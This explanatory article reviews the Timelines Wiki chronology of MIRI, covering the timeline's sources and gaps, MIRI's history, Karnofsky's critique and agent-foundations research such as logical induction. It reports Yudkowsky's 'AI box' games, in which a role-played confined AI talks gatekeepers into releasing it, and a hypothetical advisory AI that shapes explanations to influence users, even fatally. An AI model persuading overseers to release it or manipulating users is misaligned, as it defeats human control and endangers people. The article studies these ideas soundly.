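# The Timelines Wiki chronology of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: strategy, funding and research from 2000 to 2026

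## What the timeline is and how it was made

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), intending to build such a system themselves. It took its present name in January 2013, as it shifted its focus to mathematical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. By 2024 MIRI had turned mostly to policy and public communication and was trying to convince the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI systems.

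*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* is a chronology of the organisation on Timelines Wiki, a public wiki. Its dated rows run from Yudkowsky's birth in 1979 to June 2024, with more than 260 footnotes. The article on MIRI at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, cites it.

### Authors, money and versions

Issa Rice, who hosts Timelines Wiki, wrote the first version. His footnotes show that he was gathering sources by 1 June 2017, and a bibliography entry for Rice (2017), *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, is dated 30 June. The timeline began circulating publicly on 14 July 2017, an event it lists in its own row under the heading "Outside review". In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice describes writing a timeline as a form of "due diligence" on a topic. A confused newcomer can read the material in any order and still end up with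 a chronological history. Rice drafts and tracks changes on his own computer, so the wiki's revision history shows his edits only in bulk.

It is less clear who paid for the work. The timeline has a line about funding information being available, but the line gives no payer or sum. The most likely payer is Vipul Naik, who created the Donations List Website, a public record of charitable giving, and publishes a ledger of what he pays contractors. A section of that ledger, *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik*, includes $300 to Rice for about five and a half working days of coding on the donations site. Rice started that job on 15 July 2017, the day after the timeline went into circulation. Rice was therefore working for Naik that month, but the payment was for a different task and does not show who funded the timeline.

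Naik also reviewed the page twice in 2024, on 30 September and 8 December, after a contributor with the username Hith added to it. His comments, on the wiki's discussion page (Vipul (2024), *Talk:Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*), are the most useful published criticism of the timeline. Naik writes in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)* that he did contract work for the institute from January to August 2014, mostly on forecasting, under Luke Muehlhauser, then its director.

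The latest copy of the timeline that was found has storage dates of November 2024 and January 2026, but its text is probably older than both. The most recent access dates in its footnotes are from early September 2024. In his September review, Naik pointed out that the summary table's last period still ran "2015–present" under Nate Soares, who had stopped being executive director in 2023, and he asked for a row on a December 2022 event. In December he repeated several unmet requests from September but not these two, which suggests that Hith had made both changes. The stored copy has neither change, so it seems to predate the edits that Naik reviewed in December, and some of its faults may no longer exist on the live wiki.

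### Rows, labels and footnotes

The page opens with sample questions for readers and a "big picture" table of periods. The main table follows, with columns for the year, date, event type and details. Event types include Mission, Strategy, Financial, Staff, Publication, Workshop and Outside review, and readers can sort by them. The page ends with charts and a to-do list, which shows how unfinished the work is. One item is "who is Tyler Emerson?", although Emerson ran the institute for about five years and has his own line in the big-picture table.

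The labels in the stored copy are inconsistent, so sorting by them is unreliable. Six rows between 2013 and 2024 are labeled "Strategy", but the communications strategy of May 2024, which includes the aim of halting AI development worldwide, is labeled "Publication". The 2023 leadership change is labeled "Leadership", while earlier leadership changes are labeled "Staff". Many rows have no label.

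The number of rows also does not measure how much MIRI did. Twenty-five workshop rows from 2012 to 2017 all cite one list on MIRI's website, making those years look busier than years for which no such list was available. Rice knew of the problem and noted in July 2017 that 2003 and 2007 had one event each. The page lists whether MIRI had "done more things" in 2010–2013 or in 2014–2017 as a question that readers cannot yet answer from the timeline.

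The evidence behind the rows varies a good deal in kind:

- Tax returns support the statements of purpose and some of the accounts. US tax-exempt organisations file a Form 990 each year, which gives their purpose and finances.
- MIRI's own blog posts and newsletters support most rows on staff, strategy and fundraising.
- Archived web pages date changes to MIRI's websites, usually as a range. Two captures show that singinst.org began to redirect to singularity.org at some point between 16 and 28 June 2012, and they cannot narrow it further.
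- Mailing lists, above all SL4, an early list on superintelligence and the far future, support many rows from before 2005.
- Grant pages support the larger donations. For a grant of $3.75 million in October 2017, the timeline cites both MIRI's announcement and the funder's own record, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the two agree on the amount.
- Personal communication from Amy Willey Labenz, a former chief operating officer, in May 2022 supports four rows on her own career. No reader can check it.

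Much of this comes from MIRI or people close to it, which matters most for rows that contain judgements. One example is the claim in the big-picture table that Muehlhauser turned the institute around and improved its reputation with donors. Its three footnotes cite a post by Soares, his successor; a comment by Muehlhauser himself; and a comment by a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded. The claim may well be right, but it is closer to the institute's view of itself than to an outside assessment.

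### The mission statements

One of the sample questions is how MIRI's explicit mission has changed, and sorting for "Mission" brings up four rows. The wording of each comes from the line on Form 990 for the organisation's primary exempt purpose.

| Years in use | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence"; support new research and a research community in general AI and in safe and Friendly AI |
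| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI; support research and a community in safe general AI; "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", by doing research, raising awareness, advising others and, "as necessary", building such an intelligence "with humane, stable goals" |

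"Friendly AI" was SIAI's early name for AI built to have goals that are good for people, and artificial general intelligence is AI that can handle roughly the range of tasks a person can. The institute's purpose in 2000 was to create a system, but from 2010 it was to develop the theory of one, and human survival appeared among its purposes for the first time. The 2013 statement describes an outcome, regardless of who builds the machine. MIRI still kept the idea of building one itself, but moved it to the end of the list and made it conditional.

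Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, became director of research in 2007, the year "Artificial General Intelligence" entered the statement. He led the institute's work on OpenCog, a project to build such a system, and stepped down in 2010, when "develop" became "develop the theory and particulars". The timing suggests a connection between his role and the wording, but the forms don't include reasons for the changes, and the timeline doesn't record who drafted the forms.

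The wording used in the tax forms from 2000 did not change until 2006, so it does not reflect Yudkowsky's conclusion, reached between 2000 and 2003, that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. A reader who had only the tax forms would wrongly date the institute's turn to safety to either 2000, because of the word "Friendly", or 2007, because of the word "safe".

The forms are also a poor record of what MIRI did. The purposes listed for 2013 include raising awareness, yet in April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics. An organisation has good reason to word its exempt purpose broadly, since the wording has to cover whatever it may later decide to do.

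The series also stops at 2015, so it does not cover MIRI's November 2018 policy of not publishing most new research, or its later move into policy work. MIRI has stated its mission outside Form 990 too. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes a version in which MIRI's purpose is to work out "formal tools" for designing and analysing general-purpose AI cleanly, so that such AI will be safer and more reliable. This version describes the mathematical research much better than anything on the tax forms, but it is not among the Mission rows.

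### Where the periods begin and end

The big-picture table in the stored copy has eight periods. Four are leaders' tenures: Emerson (2004–2009), Michael Vassar (2009–2012), Muehlhauser (2011–2015) and Soares (from 2015). The others cover Yudkowsky's early writings on building a superhuman AI (1998–2002), the formation of the rationalist community around his blog posts on reasoning (2006–2009), MIRI's annual conference, the Singularity Summit (2006–2012), and a "change of focus" towards mathematical research (2013–present).

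MIRI has divided the same years in two other ways. Its January 2024 strategy update lists community-building from about 2006 to 2012, research on agent foundations from 2013, and a more engineering-heavy research programme from 2017 to 2020. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should believe, decide and reason about itself. MIRI's December 2025 fundraising post treats everything from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research.

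The timeline's rows for the years before 2013 fit the strategy update better than they fit the fundraising post. From 2006 to 2012 they include seven Singularity Summits, the launch of LessWrong, a visiting fellows programme and a lot of fundraising, but little technical output. The fundraising post has only one break, between research and the policy and publicity work that donors were being asked to support in 2025, presumably because that was the change that mattered to them. That is a fair way to explain a budget, but it merges the period in which MIRI found many of its later staff and supporters into the research years.

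The strategy update also covers the years after 2013 better than the timeline's summary table, which treats "2013–present" as a single period. A reader of the summary alone would miss the research programme that began in 2017, although the main table records that MIRI reported slow progress on it in December 2020. In December 2024, Naik proposed splitting the summary into one table for leaders, including Malo Bourgon, chief executive since 2023, and another for changes that cut across their tenures. This seems right to us for any chronology in which the turning points and the changes of leader fall in different years.

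### Gaps in the record

According to a notice at the top of the stored copy, the timeline's focused coverage runs until November 2021. The number of rows drops steeply after that, to four each in 2022 and 2023, and no row after May 2021 lists any funding received.

A comparison with the EA Forum article shows that the Financial rows are also incomplete before that date. The article's totals run to July 2022 and have their own footnotes.

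| Funder | Sum of the timeline's rows | EA Forum's total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $14.07 million | over $14.7 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund and its associated donors | $883,000 | nearly $900,000 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | $150,000 | over $670,000 |

The timeline is a good guide to the largest grants but not to smaller ones, partly because nobody has written down what belongs in it. Naik asked for inclusion criteria in September and December 2024, and pointed to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, which has them. Without such criteria, a missing row is weak evidence that nothing happened.

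In December Naik complained that many rows record the announcement of a project but not how it turned out. The stored copy still has this problem for some projects. For example, it lists the first of MIRI's workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, in February 2018, and the promise of many more in 2019, but not the end of the series. It does record the end of the Visible Thoughts Project, an attempt to collect training data in which a language model's reasoning would be visible. A row dated May 2024 reports the closure and the reasons for it.

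Naik also found that some of the prose read like ChatGPT's, with a "triumphalist PR tone". He didn't say which rows he meant, but the most likely candidates in the stored copy are those from 2022 onwards whose footnotes have access dates in September 2024. One of them praises MIRI's replies to government consultations as "proactive engagement". Naik thought the problem was mostly tone, but these rows also contain factual errors. One describes the January 2024 strategy in a way that does not match the document. Another dates the announcement of the Visible Thoughts bounty to April 2022, although the rows for November and December 2021 already cover it, and the footnote to the April 2022 row has a third date, April 2023.

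The timeline also gives few causes for the events it lists. Naik wrote in December that a reader could not tell from it why MIRI changed course around 2023, and he suspected that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had much to do with the change. The stored copy has no row for that release, but the AI safety timeline starts a new period with it.

Naik's largest doubt was about MIRI's influence. He had the impression, which he said might be mistaken, that its standing in the AI safety debate had declined over time, but he could find nothing in the timeline to confirm or refute this. The timeline's closest measure of influence is a table of yearly mentions on Google Scholar, made in October 2021. It counts only the phrase "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a name that did not exist before 2013, so the 28 mentions for 2000 to 2012 are almost useless for judging how well known SIAI was.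 The name change also explains at least part of the jump from 6 mentions in 2012 to 29 in 2013. The later figures are more informative. Mentions reached 128 in 2017 and had risen only to 138 by 2020. If the field was growing in those years, MIRI's share of it was shrinking, but the table doesn't count mentions of the field as a whole. Naik suggested tracking how MIRI was described over time by Larks, the pseudonymous author of a yearly review of alignment research and charities. Those reviews ended in 2021, so they don't cover the years after ChatGPT either.

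## 2000 to 2012: from building AI to warning about it

### The first plan

SIAI's founders hoped to see a superhuman AI within about ten years. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set out a plan to reach the "Singularity", meaning the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would keep improving itself until it could decide what to do next. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005.

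He posted the plan to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000. On 27 July he and the Atkinses incorporated SIAI under Georgia law. Five weeks later he marked large parts of the plan obsolete, partly because the institute now existed and partly because he had changed his approach to designing AI, but the goal stayed the same. In April 2001 SIAI obtained tax-exempt status, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, told a mailing list that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon". The Foresight Institute (2001), a nanotechnology nonprofit, published a longer announcement in which SIAI gave its long-term purpose as "designing, developing, and teaching" the seed AI that would become the first superhuman AI.

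SIAI's first planned tool for building AI was a new programming language, Flare, which it began developing on 23 July 2001 under a developer named Dmitriy Myshkin. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the Wikipedia article on SIAI, describes Flare as open source and "annotative", SIAI's own term for its design. SIAI bought a web domain for Flare that December and cancelled the project in 2003. The timeline gives no reason, but it may have been that SIAI lacked the team to build AI. In April 2003, nearly three years after SIAI's founding, Yudkowsky wrote that it still needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers".

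### When the institute turned to safety

SIAI's turn to safety has several possible dates. Its tax form for 2000 already includes the word "Friendly", and *Creating Friendly AI* came out in 2001. MIRI's recent accounts date the change to about 2003, and Wikipedia to 2005. These dates conflict less than they seem to because they mark different things.

The form is the weakest evidence of the four. Timelines Wiki dates the form's wording to the day of the founding, but organisations complete Form 990 after the year it covers has ended, so SIAI probably wrote those words in 2001. The exact filing date is unclear because Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists its returns only by the year they cover.

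The idea of Friendly AI was in public use by April 2001. In the Foresight announcement, SIAI said it was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether an artificial mind would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile" and described design features meant to make it benevolent. 2001 is therefore a good date for the start of safety as a design problem, but SIAI had not lost its enthusiasm for AI and still meant to build the machine itself soon.

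Yudkowsky's change of mind about superintelligence and human morality was complete in 2003, and it made a careless project look much more dangerous. He had also been testing whether people could keep a superintelligence confined. In two "AI box" experiments in March and July 2002, he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Both gatekeepers let him out, as did a third in 2005. Three games are not much evidence about real AI systems, but they illustrate his worry that an AI could persuade people to release it.

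SIAI's description of itself changed more slowly. In April 2004, Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* quoted it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The 2005 date fits a change in the institute's work. That year its staff gave talks on AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. By 2011 SIAI was calling itself an organisation "dedicated to researching artificial intelligence risks". But it had not given up on building AI, and its critics in 2012 still saw that as one of its aims.

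### Building a community

Community-building began as a way to recruit programmers. In the same April 2003 message, Yudkowsky said he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract the people he needed. In March 2004 SIAI appointed Tyler Emerson, who had a background in nonprofit management, marketing and fundraising, as executive director. In April it made Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, its advocacy director. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it found its largest early donor and the audience for its conference.

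That conference was the Singularity Summit, which SIAI founded with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. SIAI held the first one at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and then ran one every year until 2012, in New York in 2009 and 2011 and in the Bay Area in the other years. Admission was free at first, but in 2008 SIAI began to charge for registration and look for sponsors. The Summit made a surplus in 2010.

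Yudkowsky's book on rationality became a very long series of blog posts. He wrote most of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated there whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts as the initial content of LessWrong, and he finished the series, known as the Sequences, that April. In its list of achievements for 2009, SIAI called LessWrong a "key venue" for recruitment and said that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, begun in 2010, also brought in donors. When MIRI later asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the institute, four named the story.

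SIAI also funded work on general AI. In 2008 a grant from the institute helped start OpenCog, and the company Novamente donated software it had been writing since 2001. Ben Goertzel directed the work, and Google's summer programme for student programmers funded 11 interns. The project was hard to reconcile with the institute's warnings about AI. After Emerson left in early 2009, the institute gave OpenCog less priority, and in October 2010 Goertzel published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

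Michael Vassar, who became president in February 2009, also planned a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reported the plan after he interviewed the staff in February 2011 and asked for a list of everything the institute was doing (Karnofsky, 2011).

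### Donors and the theft

SIAI paid for all this with a small number of large gifts. Its first big fundraiser, from December 2005 to February 2006, reached the full $100,000 that Thiel had offered to match. Thiel joined the board of advisors shortly before the fundraiser closed. From December 2010 to January 2011, Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's developers, and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans offered to match donations up to $125,000.

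The best early analysis of the accounts is by an outsider, Reinhart (2011), who went through the tax returns for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI—An Examination* while deciding whether to donate. He found that Thiel and a few others supplied most of the revenue, not the broad base of small donors he had expected. In 2007, for example, three people gave $323,000 between them, including $125,000 from Thiel. SIAI had run a surplus in every year but 2008, yet it did not have enough in the bank to cover a year's spending. Reinhart thought the money was well spent and decided to give.

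He also noted a loss of $118,803 to theft in 2009. The institute has given conflicting accounts of the theft. In its Form 990 for that year, it blamed "a contractor" and dated the discovery to November, but Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, blamed two former employees. The timeline lists the two versions in separate rows without noting the conflict.

The earliest reports are about one person. A commenter in *SIAI Fundraising*, a LessWrong thread, recalled a December 2009 email in which Vassar referred to "this person". A local police log from the same month lists a single arrest, over a loss of $51,000. But the charges included conspiracy, which takes at least two people, so Muehlhauser's count of two is probably right, and SIAI may have learned the full extent of the theft only later. It is still unclear whether the two were contractors or employees.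 Muehlhauser did get the year wrong in May 2012, when he dated the theft to 2010, which is after its discovery.

Amy Willey, then an intern, says she uncovered the theft. SIAI hired her as chief compliance officer in December 2009. By July 2012 the institute had won judgments ordering both people to repay everything, but had recovered only several thousand dollars. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's reply, one participant in the board's decision said the board had expected donors to punish the institute for reporting the theft. The participant said the board reported it anyway, partly to be honest with donors and partly because embezzlers often move through several nonprofits before one prosecutes. When another commenter asked why no outside accountant audited the books, Muehlhauser answered that SIAI could not yet afford it. The independent reports on the Machine Intelligence Research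 Institute's website begin with an accountant's review for 2012, and full audits begin with 2016.

### Karnofsky's case against the institute

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog (2010) that he did not see SIAI as a strong opportunity for donors, though he planned to attend that year's Summit and was open to changing his mind. After two more years of reading and conversations, he published his full reasons on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend SIAI, but he said the specific arguments were his own. Some concerned SIAI's case about AI and others concerned the institute itself, and a reader could accept either set without the other.

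He began the first set with SIAI's own best case, in which the institute designs an AI with a goal it believes to be Friendly, proves that the design is safe, and has 100 of the world's most capable people check the proof. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90% if SIAI then switched the AI on. The proof might contain a mistake or rest on a wrong definition of safety. Even with a sound goal, the AI might have a wrong picture of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one allowed no experiments before the AI was switched on.

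Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build a "tool" than an "agent", an idea he had already discussed in Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011). Both use the data they have to calculate which action would maximize some measure. A tool then displays the result, whereas an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. Nearly all software separates calculating an action from carrying it out, so he thought programmers could leave out the second step and people could use a very capable tool to study AI safety. He complained that SIAI had barely discussed this possibility and assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent.

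Finally, he doubted that theory written in 2012 would apply to the AI people eventually built. More limited AI systems might change the world first and make the theory useless. He put the chance at over 90% that SIAI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant or unimportant. He concluded that SIAI's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had any, it would raise the risk by encouraging people to build agents.

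His objections to the organisation did not depend on any of this. SIAI had few impressive endorsements, and the public remarks of Thiel and Kurzweil suggested to him that even they did not share its views on Friendliness. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational but had few achievements to support this. They published little research and spent much of their time on LessWrong and rationality training. He considered the theft, which equalled more than a fifth of the 2009 budget of $541,080, a serious failure of hiring or controls. He also rejected the argument that a tiny chance of success would justify a donation when the stakes were so high, and noted that leading figures at SIAI rejected it too. He thought donors who cared about such risks would do better to put the money in a fund for later grants.

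### The replies

SIAI largely accepted the criticism of how it was run. Muehlhauser had become executive director in November 2011, seven months after arriving as an intern, and had seen a draft of Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways that SIAI had never clearly explained. In the discussion under the post, he listed recent improvements, such as having three or four people regularly check the bank accounts. Many of them were standard advice for nonprofits, and he pointed out that they cost less than things SIAI had already paid for, such as Goertzel's AI research. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had never been able to run the organisation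 and had known it. The people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and donations had kept SIAI going until it found Muehlhauser.

Muehlhauser defended the time spent on community-building. He argued that a research team needed at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians, and that SIAI had to find supporters before it could have either. That is a reasonable account of the years since 2003, though it is also an admission that the institute had done little of the research it was known for. Karnofsky answered that a broader mission only raised the standard SIAI had to meet, because donors would find it harder to check whether the money was achieving anything.

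SIAI conceded much less about AI. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that a tool capable of outthinking people would need most of the same safety work as an agent. It would still have to model the world, find good plans among far too many to check, and work out what its user wanted. Leaving out self-modification would remove only one part of the problem.

Yudkowsky's best argument concerned the display step. A very capable tool might recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, and no human could verify it. The programmers would then want plans that people could understand, so the tool would have to choose its explanations by their effect on the user. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits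 suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. This is a good answer to the idea that a tool is safe because it only gives advice. It is weaker against a tool that reports its calculations in a fixed format, which is closer to what Karnofsky had described, but such a tool would also be less useful for plans that nobody could follow.

Yudkowsky also denied that SIAI had overlooked something obvious, saying that eminent AI researchers had proposed many different solutions and tool AI was not among them. He added that most software does not wait for approval. Cars adjust their own stability control, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Muehlhauser argued that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had already written that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore SIAI's safety theory too, so the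 remedy would be security measures to stop them. He also worried that the theory would go out of date. Muehlhauser replied that part of a research team's job would be to judge which work was likely to stay relevant.

### The sale of the Summit

Over the rest of 2012 SIAI gave up much of what Karnofsky had called a distraction, though not always because of him. It was already turning its rationality training into a separate organisation, and had announced its name, the Center for Applied Rationality, three days before his post. In November it held its first week-long research workshop, on logic, probability and reflection. On 6 December Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology, announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit.

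The Summit made money in 2010, so the institute probably sold it more to narrow its focus than for financial reasons. Joshua Fox, a supporter, welcomed the sale, saying the event had always been "off-topic" for the institute. Willey, who had produced the Summits since 2010, left around the same time. Singularity University did not continue the original tradition. EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, which Willey later helped to organise, took on some of the Summit's character.

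## 2013 to 2020: mathematical research, large grants and secrecy

### The new name and the turn to mathematics

When the Singularity Institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, it also agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that their community was now large enough to supply researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them. Research would get a much larger share of the money in 2013.

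When it announced its new name on 30 January, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation with a narrow or "partisan" name. They had also warned that an organisation's work can change, so its name should be general. That was good advice, because MIRI has changed direction more than once since then without needing another name.

MIRI (2013) announced its new strategy on 13 April in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, after three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. MIRI planned to put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were also taking on outreach, with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

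MIRI also had to choose between kinds of research. It thought strategic research on AI risk was valuable but hard to buy, because few people could do it well and nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. Some philosophical questions, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely. Mathematical problems were much easier to give to outsiders, because any mathematician with the right background could understand them and take an interest without first accepting MIRI's views on AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, had commented on one draft result within hours. Such interest appealed to MIRI, which Karnofsky had criticised a year earlier for its lack of impressive endorsements.

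MIRI tested the idea with small workshops, which cost about $5,000 each, before hiring many people. The first, in November 2012, had four participants and produced a probabilistic way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own notion of truth. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser estimated that the institute had published roughly as much Friendly AI research that year as in all earlier years combined, though the earlier output was small. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), he kept the same strategy and left most outreach to university groups and to others such as Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley.

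Nate Soares, then at Google, came to a workshop in December 2013. He joined MIRI a few months later and became executive director in June 2015, when Muehlhauser left to work at Open Philanthropy.

### What agent foundations asked

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's research agenda. Much of the agenda concerns how to design an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has, a problem the paper divides into four topics.

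The first was how an agent should model a world that contains it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives one bit of data at a time and considers every computable explanation, favouring the simple ones. This predictor is separate from the world it predicts, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world. Nobody had a formal account of how a system in that position should reason.

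Decision theory raised a related puzzle. A deterministic program that compares three actions will take only one of them. It is logically impossible for the program to take either of the others, yet to choose well it needs a sensible answer about what would happen if it did.

Logical uncertainty is doubt about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows, but that it has not had time to work out. "Vingean reflection", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. An AI system that designs a smarter successor cannot predict everything the successor will do, so it needs a more general reason to trust the successor. Mathematical proof does not easily provide one. A theorem of Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that relies on such a system therefore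 cannot use it to justify trusting a successor that reasons in the same way.

MIRI thought the answers would matter for safety because testing alone could not show how a very capable system would behave in new situations. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of an evolutionary search program meant to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The program would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant.

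Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon did for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the full tree, but programmers can use the description to understand what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields the application had come before the theory, but argued that this order was too dangerous when a mistake could cost lives.

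### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result from this agenda is about logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a flaw in applying ordinary probability theory to mathematics. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is a 7, because a true statement follows from anything. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated it.

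Their solution treats beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each sentence, and a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A slow deductive process adds theorems to a growing list. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices, using any strategy computable in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

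Garrabrant and colleagues valued a trader's holdings on a given day under every way of labelling sentences true or false that the published theorems had not yet ruled out. A trader "exploits" the market if, under these valuations taken over all days, its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

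Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process outputs a proof on day 10.

| End of day | Shares held | Total paid | Worst value not yet ruled out | Worst net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $10 | +$5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | $100 | +$50.00 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever. This cannot happen in a market that meets the criterion, so the price has to rise towards $1.

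Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues described two sentences that cannot be proved individually, although it can be proved that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of each, one at 20 cents and the other at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the proof that at least one is true appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every case still possible. Each trader can therefore correct one small inconsistency, and the market combines the corrections.

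The main theorem is that a computable market can meet the criterion. The algorithm combines the traders into one "trading firm", limits what each can lose, and searches for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit that day. Such prices exist because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, a trader could buy a sentence meaning "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, leaving no price at which trading could settle.

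Many good properties follow from the criterion. Prices converge and become logically consistent in the limit. If a simple program generates a series of theorems that are very hard to prove, the market eventually gives each new one a high probability long before it is proved. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the market gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely slow, and they proved that nobody can compute in general how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a theorem. It cannot choose which questions to work on, so nobody can direct it to one conjecture that matters for a decision. It is not guaranteed to give sensible answers to questions about impossible cases, which the decision theory problem required. It finds new theories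 only by brute force, going through all the efficient methods of spotting patterns.

### Machine learning and Dewey's doubts

Most of the field was working on machine learning, and MIRI briefly had a programme for it too. On 27 July 2016 it announced an agenda called "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", and it held four workshops on machine learning and safety between August 2016 and April 2017. On 4 July 2017 it said that it would do relatively little on the agenda over the next year. According to Timelines Wiki, this was because Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left and Andrew Critch had taken leave. MIRI had not rejected the agenda, but it had too few people to pursue it fully without these three.

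Three days later Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his doubts about agent foundations. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that people who did not understand what an advanced AI was doing should be very worried. But he thought mature research of this kind had only about a 20% chance of significantly helping anyone build aligned AI, even if there was little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches.

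One of his reasons was that he could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He thought agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if advanced AI arrived soon, because that AI would be more likely to resemble the machine learning of his day. He also thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason as people do, using human examples and feedback. The systems that followed did come out of machine learning.

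Dewey also gave weight to the lack of interest among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers about five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey thought MIRI's distance from academia explained why few philosophers had taken up its work on decision theory, which he rated highly. He did not think it explained AI researchers' lack of interest in agent foundations, because they had taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction.

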